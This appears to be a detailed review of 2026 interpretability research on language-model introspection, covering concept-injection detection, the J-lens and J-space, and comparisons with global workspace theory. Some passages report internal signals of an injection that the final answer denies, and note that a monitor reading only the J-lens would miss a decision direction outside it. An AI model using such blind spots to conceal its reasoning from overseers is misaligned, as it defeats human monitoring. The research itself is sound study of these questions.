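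*Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post that makes this criticism, compared the logits of 14 open-weight models. Injection tended to weaken strong preferences. It moved answers to "Is the Earth flat?" towards yes and, in several models, answers to "Is the Earth round?" towards no. On average, answers to the detection question moved no further than answers to the factual ones, but models varied widely. Answers to the detection question moved 4.1 logits further towards yes in one model and 2.8 logits less in another.

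A better control is to ask the model questions that sound like the detection question but whose correct answer is no. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, did this with two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Under a strong injection, Qwen said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported injections in another model as often as in itself. It said yes to the real question more often than to any of the false ones only at some layers, so only its answers at those layers count as evidence of detection.

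*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of the yes-bias explanation in Gemma 3 27B. If the model detected a concept because its vector pointed partly along a single direction that favours yes, then for any two concepts A and B, the vectors A − B and B − A would push in opposite directions, and at most one of them could produce a report. For pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, both vectors produced reports in 23% of cases, which a single direction cannot explain. The study did find one direction that accounted for part of the variation between concepts, so a bias may still contribute.

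The evidence against the yes-or-no test is strongest for small models. For Claude, the control that counted answers does not rule out some bias, and outsiders cannot measure the logits. Tasks with more than two possible answers avoid this problem.

### Signals that fade before the answer

A model may detect an injection internally and still deny it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent Introspection* with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using a stricter form of injection. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply to it, then stopped and asked whether the model had detected an injection. Because the injection had ended and the reply contained no trace of the concept, any effect had to come through the keys and values that a transformer stores for earlier tokens so that later positions can attend to them.

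Given only a description of the experiment, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document that explained how transformers can access their earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

To see where the signal was lost, they used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at intermediate layers as if each were the last. With an injection, the probability of yes approached 100% at around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their much larger models. Even when the models denied an injection, the ratio of yes to no in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without one. Injection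 lowered this ratio on ordinary questions whose answer was no, so a general push towards yes does not explain the increase.

Later layers process an intermediate layer's output before the model answers, so a reading from that layer doesn't show that the model knows about the injection and conceals it. The later layers might suppress a correct report or weigh it against other evidence. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged claims of unusual abilities, that such claims may be rare in training text, or that models default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar, but they did not test these explanations.

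The effect also varied greatly with the prompt, in ways that are hard to explain. The researchers averaged the accuracy on trials with an injection and the accuracy on trials without one, so guessing would give 50%. The average was 70% with the informative document, and 84% with the same document when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights. It was also 84% when the prompt replaced the document with meaningless filler text and asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

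Another doubt is that the model's uncertainty may account for part of the effect. Injection hardly changed its answers to control questions with obvious answers, but it moved the probability of yes by up to 26 percentage points on controls that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, the probability shifted more on those questions than on the one about injection. However, the largest shift on the injection question, 39 points, was bigger than any on the controls.

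### Detecting without identifying

Lindsey's measure required a model to report an injection and name it. Lederman and Mahowald separated the two, using 821 concepts. These are the rates at the best layer for each measure, leaving out incoherent replies:

| Model | Reports an injection | Names the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model raised a false alarm, though there were only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

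"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial information about the injected concept, their mistakes should instead have resembled it, such as "music" for "trumpets". Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

Detection and identification also responded differently to changes in the experiment. When the researchers replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the concept word itself, Qwen named the concept correctly 24% of the time at one layer, up from 6%, while its detection rate rose by at most about 11 points at any layer. When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, detection barely changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often, especially after injections in later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into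 the reply, and correct ones came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The right name appears later because the continuing injection makes that word more likely. *Introspection or entropy?* reports a result that fits this account. Models asked whether they detected an injected thought about oceans were about as likely to say yes when the injected concept was something unrelated as when it was "oceans".

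Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side, because they ended the injection before asking the model to identify the concept. They gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and read its choice of number from a late layer, so a tendency to write the concept word cannot explain its choice. With the most favourable prompt, Qwen chose the right number 99.9% of the time for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread".

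But the model might still choose "death" because the stored keys and values carry traces of death, much as they would if the earlier text had mentioned it. Lederman and Mahowald object that choosing the right word shows that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them as effects of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The model was also best at choosing the injected concept from the list under a prompt with which it detected injections no better than chance, so naming a concept and noticing an injection may be largely separate abilities in this model too.

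A study of models that take images found slightly stronger evidence that a model can name an injected concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Gemma 3 27B while showing it a plain grey image. The model gave the exact word in 31% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. The same injection was active in both cases, so it did not simply make the model say the word. But the result did not generalise to the other five models. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, reported 61% of injections and named only 3% of them.

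Lederman and Mahowald's term "content-agnostic" describes what the report contains and does not imply that every concept is equally easy to detect. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected an injection of "trees" 97% of the time and never detected one of "monuments".

### A default answer of no

Macar and colleagues, whose study Lindsey helped to supervise, traced how Gemma 3 27B gets from an injection to an answer. They used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of a model's feedforward layers that break their computation into more interpretable features. Some features in later layers, which the researchers call gates, push the answer towards no. Gates are most active when there is no injection, and an injection in either direction along a concept's vector tends to make them less active.

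Many features in earlier layers, which the researchers call evidence carriers, suppress the gates. Each becomes more active as an injection in its preferred direction gets stronger. Some respond to a specific subject, such as geological terms for the concept "granite", while others respond to interjections or changes of topic. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and no small group is essential. A model with this design can detect many kinds of disturbance even though the gates receive no information about which kind occurred, which would explain why it can detect an injection without identifying it.

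Interventions on the gates support their role in detection. Normally, Gemma detected 39.5% of injections. When the researchers reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, the rate fell to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from a run with an injection into one without, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the gates had a smaller effect on naming. When the researchers started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, the reset lowered its rate of correct naming from 57.7% to 46.2%.

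The ability appears during post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. Before that stage, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, training the model to imitate example answers did not help. Reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Training on the same pairs with the preferences shuffled had almost no effect. Pairs from any single subject area produced at least some of the ability.

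Learning to prefer better answers makes a model able to detect injections, possibly because it trains the model to answer no to strange questions by default. Only an unusual state then produces a yes, so false alarms no longer hide any detection signal. This explanation is consistent with the gates being much weaker in the original model, but Macar and colleagues did not show that answering no by default is enough on its own.

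### Finding the altered position

Hahami and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on a task where a general bias towards answering yes would not help. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. The model, which had failed the yes-or-no test, was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when they injected the concept at a later layer.

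Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added the option of reporting no injection. Their prompt lists ten unrelated words, and the experimenter either injects a concept at one of them or does nothing. The model must answer with the label of the altered position or "none". The researchers take the allowed answer with the highest logit at the first output token, so the model has no earlier text of its own to learn from and no other model has to judge the reply. These are averages over six ways of labelling the positions:

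| Model | Finds the altered position | Answers "none" when nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The researchers chose the test concepts from the 300 that were easiest to locate in separate trials, so these rates do not apply to concepts in general. Performance also depended on the labels. With shuffled digits, Llama answered "none" correctly only 13% of the time.

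Each attention layer contains units called heads, which each compute their own queries, keys and values. Two groups of these heads do different parts of the task. In each model, the researchers selected 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers. Copying these heads' outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one made the model more likely to report a position. Copying them from a run without an injection into a run with one suppressed reports, even when later heads still carried information about the position.

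Each model has only one or two of those later heads, which are called "router heads" and attend to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to a different position, the model often reported that position instead. In another test, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models reported the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3–5%. A model can therefore have the location available for its answer without reporting any change.

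The injections in this experiment were very large and very early. Just after the first layer of Llama and Gemma, the researchers added a vector five or six times as long as the original activation. If the two vectors are at right angles, the added one accounts for about 96% of the squared length of the result. That early in the model, the residual stream still mostly encodes which word is in the text, so the injection nearly replaces the word with something else. The model might notice the injection as it would notice a very strange input. The same concern applies to the task used by Hahami and colleagues, which worked only with early injections.

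### Can models tell an injection from a strange prompt?

Singh and colleagues argue that injection experiments test whether a model can detect something unusual, not whether it monitors its own activations. In Lindsey's design, "my activations were changed" and "my state is unusual" are both true on every trial with an injection and both false on every other trial, so a correct answer cannot show which of the two the model is tracking.

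To separate them, they added a condition that changes only the prompt and leaves the activations alone. Just before the description of the experiment, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both passed the original test, with a substantial detection rate and few false alarms, but they also often reported an injection in the prompt-only condition.

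The test's design partly explains this mistake, because the model could choose only between an injected thought and nothing. The researchers added a third answer, that the text had manipulated the model. Llama then scored close to chance and favoured the answer that someone had changed its activations. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely passed the original test but failed this one.

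Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, such as being grounded and internal. They cite their gate heads as evidence that the models do not simply translate the change into an answer, because information about the position is not enough to produce a report when the gates are off.

They also argue that the models do not respond to just any disturbance. When the injected vectors were random but the same size as the concept vectors, the models found the right position in only 0–7% of trials and reported positions no more often than without an injection. Accuracy was also low, at 1–11%, when a listed word was replaced with the concept word and no activations were changed directly.

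These controls rule out a detector that responds only to the size of a disturbance, but they are weaker evidence against a detector of unusual states in general. The researchers had selected the concepts, layer and strength because they worked well together, but had not selected the random vectors this way. The models also did badly on many unselected concepts. The word replacement is also not a close match for Singh and colleagues' condition, because an instruction to be obsessed is much more unusual than one unrelated word among ten others.

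The remaining disagreement is about what counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold. Its report would depend on an internal change, but few people would say that the program represents its own state. Adding a second switch, like the gate heads, would not obviously change this. But Singh and colleagues accept that a system might represent its own state without knowing what caused it. Failing their three-way test therefore does not prove that a model cannot introspect, though it does show that the model's report of an injection need not be about an injection.

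Other experiments have tested whether models confuse injected concepts with what they read or see. Lindsey injected a concept while Claude models read an unrelated sentence. The models could often name the concept and still copy the sentence correctly, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. But Lindsey told the models there was a "thought" to report, so they did not have to work out whether one was there.

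Gemma 3 27B did badly on a similar task with images. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that the model reported 45% of injections when shown a grey image. When the image showed an unrelated object, the rate fell to 15%, and the model correctly named the injected concept as a thought in only 3% of trials. Stronger injections made it more likely to claim that it could see the concept. With a differently worded prompt, it reported an injected thought for 93% of images of objects when nothing had been injected. Shown an apple, it reported "temptation", a natural association with the picture, as an injected thought.

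### Detection, naming or the final report?

Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that makes it refuse requests. Detection of a fairly weak injection then rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection even more, by about 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training data, without increasing false alarms. Much of the original failure was therefore in reporting, because the model had usable information about the injection but answered no.

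Removing Gemma's tendency to deny injections made it report more of them, but did not make it better at naming the ones it reported. The share of all trials in which it reported an injection and named it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Among the injections it reported, however, it named 43% correctly before the change and 38% after.

The limits of detection seem to depend more on how the model responds to a change than on the change's size. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that their models located well with concepts the models located badly. For the well-located concepts, the main change in the keys was only 1.1 to 1.2 times as large, but the gate heads' queries responded to it 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. An injection can therefore alter the residual stream substantially and still go unreported because few later heads respond to its direction.

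In the open-weight models, the tendency to say no is the easiest of these limits to remove. Poor identification is harder to remove, and the models are least reliable at telling an injection apart from an unusual input. Lindsey's Claude models may do better at this, but nobody has published the three-way test on them.

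## Which of its internal representations can a model put into words?

In the injection experiments, a model could contain a usable signal about a concept and still fail to name it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, suggests that this happens because Claude models can report, and reason flexibly with, only a small part of what they represent. One model tracked the length of a line well enough to break the text in the right place, but the number was not in a form it could state until a question required it. The evidence for a division between reportable and other representations is good, although the method guarantees some of the results.

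### The J-lens

The J-lens (short for Jacobian lens) turns an activation into a ranked list of the words that it disposes the model to say, either immediately or later in the text. A very small change to the residual stream h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at every position t′ ≥ t. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles the shift, so a table of numbers called the Jacobian, ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, can describe the relationship. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the j-th number of h_ℓ,t.

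The Jacobian varies from text to text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions in a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, which gives one table per layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's usual last steps, a normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In effect, J_ℓ replaces all the layers above ℓ. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector of one token.

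Averaging over texts separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one particular text. Suppose that strengthening a "France" direction always raises the score of "France" by 1, and raises "Paris" by 3 in the one text in ten that contains a question about a capital. A Jacobian from one of those texts would label the direction "Paris", but the average would label it "France", because it gives "France" 1 and "Paris" only 0.3. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds that a token's J-lens vector is the direction in which a small step raises the token's average score the most, because an average of gradients is the gradient of the average.

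An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a table for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's output. For a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from the early layers onward. Of the three lenses, the J-lens was the worst at predicting the next token but the best at recovering known intermediate steps.

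In practice, some pairs of positions contribute more to the average than others. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the largest Jacobians link a position to itself or involve a few special positions. The paper treats the other Jacobians as noise and proposes building the lens without them.

### The J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than its residual stream has dimensions, so any activation is a combination of J-lens vectors. Far fewer activations are combinations of only a few of them. The J-space at a layer is the set of all sums of positive multiples of at most k J-lens vectors, where k is usually 25 or less.

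Suppose the activations have two dimensions, the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and k is 1. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin. The point on these rays nearest to the activation (3, 4) is (0, 4), which is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is (3, 0). The component accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the activation's squared length.

The J-space is therefore not a smaller space inside the residual stream, a misunderstanding that the online discussion *a global workspace in language models* tried to correct. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the J-space component never explained more than 10% of the activation variance beyond what random directions would explain.

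### A concept in two parts

If a model's reports depend on the J-space, changing the part of a concept that lies in the J-space should change those reports, and changing the rest should not. Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors much as Lindsey had and split each into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. When they swapped the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model named rugby instead of soccer. They repeated such swaps using only the J-space component of each concept vector, and then only the remainder, scaling every change to the same size.

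A second experiment used concepts that the model needs for an answer but never outputs. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in its internal representation changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers derived a vector for each hidden concept from several different prompts that implied it. The J-space component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the vector's variance.

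| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers | New answer to a two-step question ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, they kept the concept's J-lens coordinates at their normal values so that later layers could not use the remainder to rebuild the concept in the J-space.

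The results for naming partly follow from the definition of the lens. A change along a word's J-lens vector should increase the model's tendency to say that word more than any other change of the same size. Splitting a concept vector also leaves a remainder roughly at right angles to the selected J-lens vectors, so a small step along the remainder has almost no average effect on the scores of those words. The 0% may also partly follow from the method, because near the end of the network a word's J-lens coordinate is almost the same as its logit, and holding it fixed at every layer would block nearly any route to saying the word. The results are still informative, since the definition does not guarantee that large changes in particular contexts will have the same effects as tiny changes do on average, but they are less informative than the contrast between 59% and 5% suggests.

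The two-step questions provide better evidence. The lens measures how the "ant" direction affects the chance of saying "ant", but its definition doesn't imply that the direction would make the model answer 6. Swapping the concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the concept swap worked only because the J-lens vector for "ant" contained a little of the vector for "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. With single J-lens vectors and a separate set of 50 questions, swaps succeeded 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

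The model can also use the same vector for several purposes. When the researchers swapped the "France" vector for the "China" vector, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them with directions that differ from the J-lens vectors of the number words.

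### Counting the characters in a line

The clearest case of information that a model uses but cannot immediately report involves text with a fixed line width. To continue such text, a model must know roughly how long its lines are. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with three different tasks and looked for numbers near the top of the J-lens readout.

When the model had to continue the text, it broke the line at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the readout anywhere in the prompt. When it had to state the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions. When it had to give only the first letter of the count, it answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote a number.

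The researchers then swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties. This changed the stated length from 46 to 65 and the first letter from "F" to "S", but it didn't move the line break. Without the swap, the model nearly always did all three tasks correctly across eleven passages, and the swap had the same pattern of effects.

The unchanged line break adds little evidence, because swapping two J-lens coordinates that are both close to zero barely alters the activation. The absence of numbers from the readout is more important. The line break shows that the model had learned the length and was using it, but the length was not in the form the model draws on for a report. Asking for the number was enough to bring it into the J-space, though how the question does this is unknown.

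In a similar experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-space readout about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model identify the passage as French. The model also named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the country's currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish, although the swap should have made the two languages look the same.

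These results held across eight passages and show that the model can write Spanish without the word "Spanish" at the positions the researchers altered. But the researchers made the swap only in the question, so the model could still attend to the unaltered passage, including any J-space content there, while continuing the text. The experiment is good evidence that reporting a language and writing in it draw on different sources, but weaker evidence that writing never uses the J-space.

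### Removing the J-space

To find out what else depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any word the model was about to say, since removing those would have directly prevented the answer.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text hardly changed. Scores for summarising, translating and writing sonnets fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model also did worse on mathematics problems when it had to answer directly, but the drop was much smaller when it could write out its steps. Writing down intermediate results seems to partly replace the J-space.

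The researchers call the unaffected tasks "automatic" and suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that does not need the J-space. It would then be true by definition that automatic tasks do not need it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need it.

Removing part of the J-space also changed how models described their experiences. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally used the language of feeling and sensation, but after the removal it wrote fluently in a detached, mechanical way. Other changes of the same size had little effect. The removal also had this effect when the model described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support rich descriptions of experience in general, and the result provides little evidence about whether the model's descriptions of itself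 are true.

### About 25 directions, but fewer ideas

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how much the J-space holds at once by reconstructing each activation from an increasing number of J-lens vectors. They stopped when adding another vector helped no more than adding a random direction would. In the middle layers, the typical number of vectors was about 25.

The 25 words in the readout can represent fewer than 25 ideas, because related words appear together. After the model had read "shark", the readout already included "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of those already read were present at any point, even counting words that appeared at any of the middle layers. Only one or two were present at a single layer. With a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared once the model had read the first few, including animals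 it had not read yet. In that case, the readout probably represents the category "animals" rather than a memory of each word. When the list changed to colours, the animals soon disappeared.

Attention complicates any comparison with human memory. A word that has left the J-space at one position is still in the activations stored for earlier positions, so the model may be able to bring it back when a question requires it.

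### Control by instruction

In the neurofeedback experiments, models shifted their activations only slightly, if at all, when they couldn't choose their own text. Results are much stronger when the instruction names the target. Gurnee and colleagues told models to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, and "orange" reached the top of the J-lens readout in the middle of the word "crookedly". When models were told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, "nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers.

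Much of this effect comes from mentioning the target rather than from the model's control. On these two kinds of task, merely mentioning the target in the prompt put it into the J-space on most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling the model *not* to think about the target left it there about as often as mentioning it did. Telling the model that the target was irrelevant gives better evidence of control, because the target then appeared much less often than after a bare mention.

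Instructions also seem to affect the J-space more than the rest of the activations. When the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, it represented "python" much more strongly in the J-space. A separate probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, barely responded to the instruction, though it responded strongly to real Python. The model had apparently added a label without changing how it processed the code.

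Two concepts shared the J-space at the same token about as often as chance would predict, but a concept and a calculation rarely did. The result of the calculation appeared prominently in 95% of trials, but in 72% when the model also had to think about a concept.

The researchers found a possible sign of self-monitoring when models failed to suppress a thought. When Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence after being told not to think about a concept, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the readout in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. In the version before post-training, the rates were 17% and 30%. The words never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. This looks like a second-order representation, but the instruction itself might produce these words even when the suppression works, and the researchers did not test that possibility.

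### Concepts without a single token

The J-lens has a vector for each token, so it can name only concepts with single-token names. It shows "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot", and "prompt injection" as two words that a reader has to connect. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show what has eight legs.

This is a limit of the lens, and the model may not share it. Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative for about 12,700 common words, some of them several tokens long. For each word w, they averaged the activations at points where w would naturally come next, and calculated

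t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is that average, μ is the average for all the words, Σ records how the activations vary together, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Exchanging the vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven in this version changed the nationality that the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. The new method worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as words got longer. However, it sometimes jumped to the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

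The lens may also miss content in the early layers. Its readouts make no sense in roughly the first third of the network, either because nothing there is ready to be reported or because the average Jacobian poorly approximates the effect of so many later layers. One experiment suggests that the model's processing does change at about that depth. The researchers gave the model a blend of two country names as a single input vector. In the early layers, the activations stayed between those for the two countries, roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they settled close to one country or the other. The researchers measured this without the J-lens, so the change is not an artefact of the lens, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

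### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments for *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. They used Qwen 3.6 27B and calculated the lens from only 25 texts.

The replication had mixed results. It reproduced the findings on text in several languages and on misspelt words. Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak effect on the model's reports, in the expected direction, and control by instruction worked moderately well. The experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

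On two-step questions, swapping the hidden concept seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer always worked better, so the model might never take the first step. It could combine general French associations with the request for a capital city and produce "Paris" without first representing France. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to rule this out. He considers the original study's timing results good evidence against this explanation for Claude.

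Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-lens gives useful but noisy access to it. He expects false positives as well as missed concepts, and trusts the lens more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. He is wary of experiments that remove a word from a model's activations and then examine long generated text. Removing "fictional", for example, may simply make the model less likely to write that word, and what it writes affects what it does next.

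The Qwen experiments also showed that a model's vocabulary affects what the lens can find. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these tended to appear in the readout at ambiguous sentences, including puns and crossword clues. Pushing the activations away from the corresponding representations made the model less likely to recognise puns, though removing them had little effect. If English-language models have similar representations, a lens limited to English tokens might have no token for them.

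### Decisions outside the J-space

Later studies have tested whether J-space directions influence behaviour more than other directions do. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) examined cases in which the Italian model Minerva-7B repeated a falsehood from the prompt although the true answer was readable with the J-lens. Removing the J-lens direction of the false word restored the right answer in 11 of 25 cases. Removing a random direction never did, nor did removing the direction of a probe that detected true statements with 77% accuracy.

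This is another case of a readable property that does not control the output, but it is weaker evidence for a special J-space. Removing a word's direction makes the word harder for the model to say, so the model may fall back on its next choice, which is often the truth. Directions taken from the unembedding also worked. The probe's direction was for truth in general, not for the particular false word.

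*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern. In one experiment, a model accepted in 46.7% of trials. Swapping the J-space component of its activations left the acceptance rate between 45% and 46.7%, whether that component consisted of 5 J-lens vectors or 200. Swapping the remainder reduced the rate to zero. A random change of the same size to the remainder reduced the rate only to 35%, or to 28% when the J-space component was swapped too, so disruption alone does not explain the result. The direction that controlled this decision lay outside the J-space, so a monitor reading only the J-lens would have missed it.

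### The brain's global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the global workspace, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In Baars's theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all these processes, including those that produce speech. The researchers base their comparison on this availability, known as access consciousness, and take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

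Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, responded at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They call the finding a landmark and list parallels with the theory: the contents are reportable and limited, many processes can use them, and deliberate reasoning, unlike routine processing, depends on them. They also see early signs of self-monitoring, which they regard as a second requirement for machine consciousness.

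Dehaene and Naccache were less sure about capacity and "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. An estimate of 25 concepts seemed high, since people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory. After their first draft, Gurnee and colleagues added the experiments with blended words, lists and simultaneous tasks, and the results made the J-space look more like the human workspace. Dehaene and Naccache are still unsure whether its limits resemble those of people. They also point out that the brain's workspace is thought to rely on particular neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space is a set of directions across ordinary units.

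The largest difference is recurrence. In the brain, activity circulates and can sustain a thought, but information in a transformer moves through the layers only once for each token. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) accepts the J-space as an example of a global workspace within a single pass, but notes that this does not establish the recurrence that several theories of consciousness require. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed assessing AI systems against a list of such requirements from different theories. Under that approach, evidence for a workspace would count towards some items on the list without settling others.

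The feedforward layers in the middle of the network amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. This suggests that the vectors are broadcast to many processes, but the result partly follows from how the lens is constructed, because the researchers chose these vectors for their effects on later layers. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow in a consistent way, and argue that this explains earlier findings. They take no view on whether such directions form a global workspace.

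An experiment on attention heads is harder to explain this way. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads in the middle layers that best copied J-lens vectors from one position to another. The rate at which the model named an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. Switching off the selected heads changed the model's top choice for the next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, so these heads matter much more for reporting an injected concept than for routine prediction.

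*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) argues that a true workspace must also send information that other processes *use*, and that removing or swapping the information may not show whether they do. Suppose one part of a network encodes who holds a football, and another encodes where each person is. The first part might send the holder's name, which the second uses to look up the football's location. Or the first might send the location itself, which the second merely passes on. In both cases, the network fails when the connection is cut.

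Their test replaces the message sent to the network's second part with one from another situation, using facts chosen so that the answer shows how the second part uses the message. In the original situation, Jeff has the ball and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other, Bill has the ball and is in the kitchen. If the second part ignores the new message, the answer is "room". If it passes on a finished answer, the answer is "kitchen". The answer is "hospital" only if the second part receives "Bill" and looks him up in its own memory. Small networks built around a workspace gave this last answer in 97% of cases. But two other networks that differed only in their training data used opposite methods, and they could not be distinguished by accuracy, removal or an ordinary swap.

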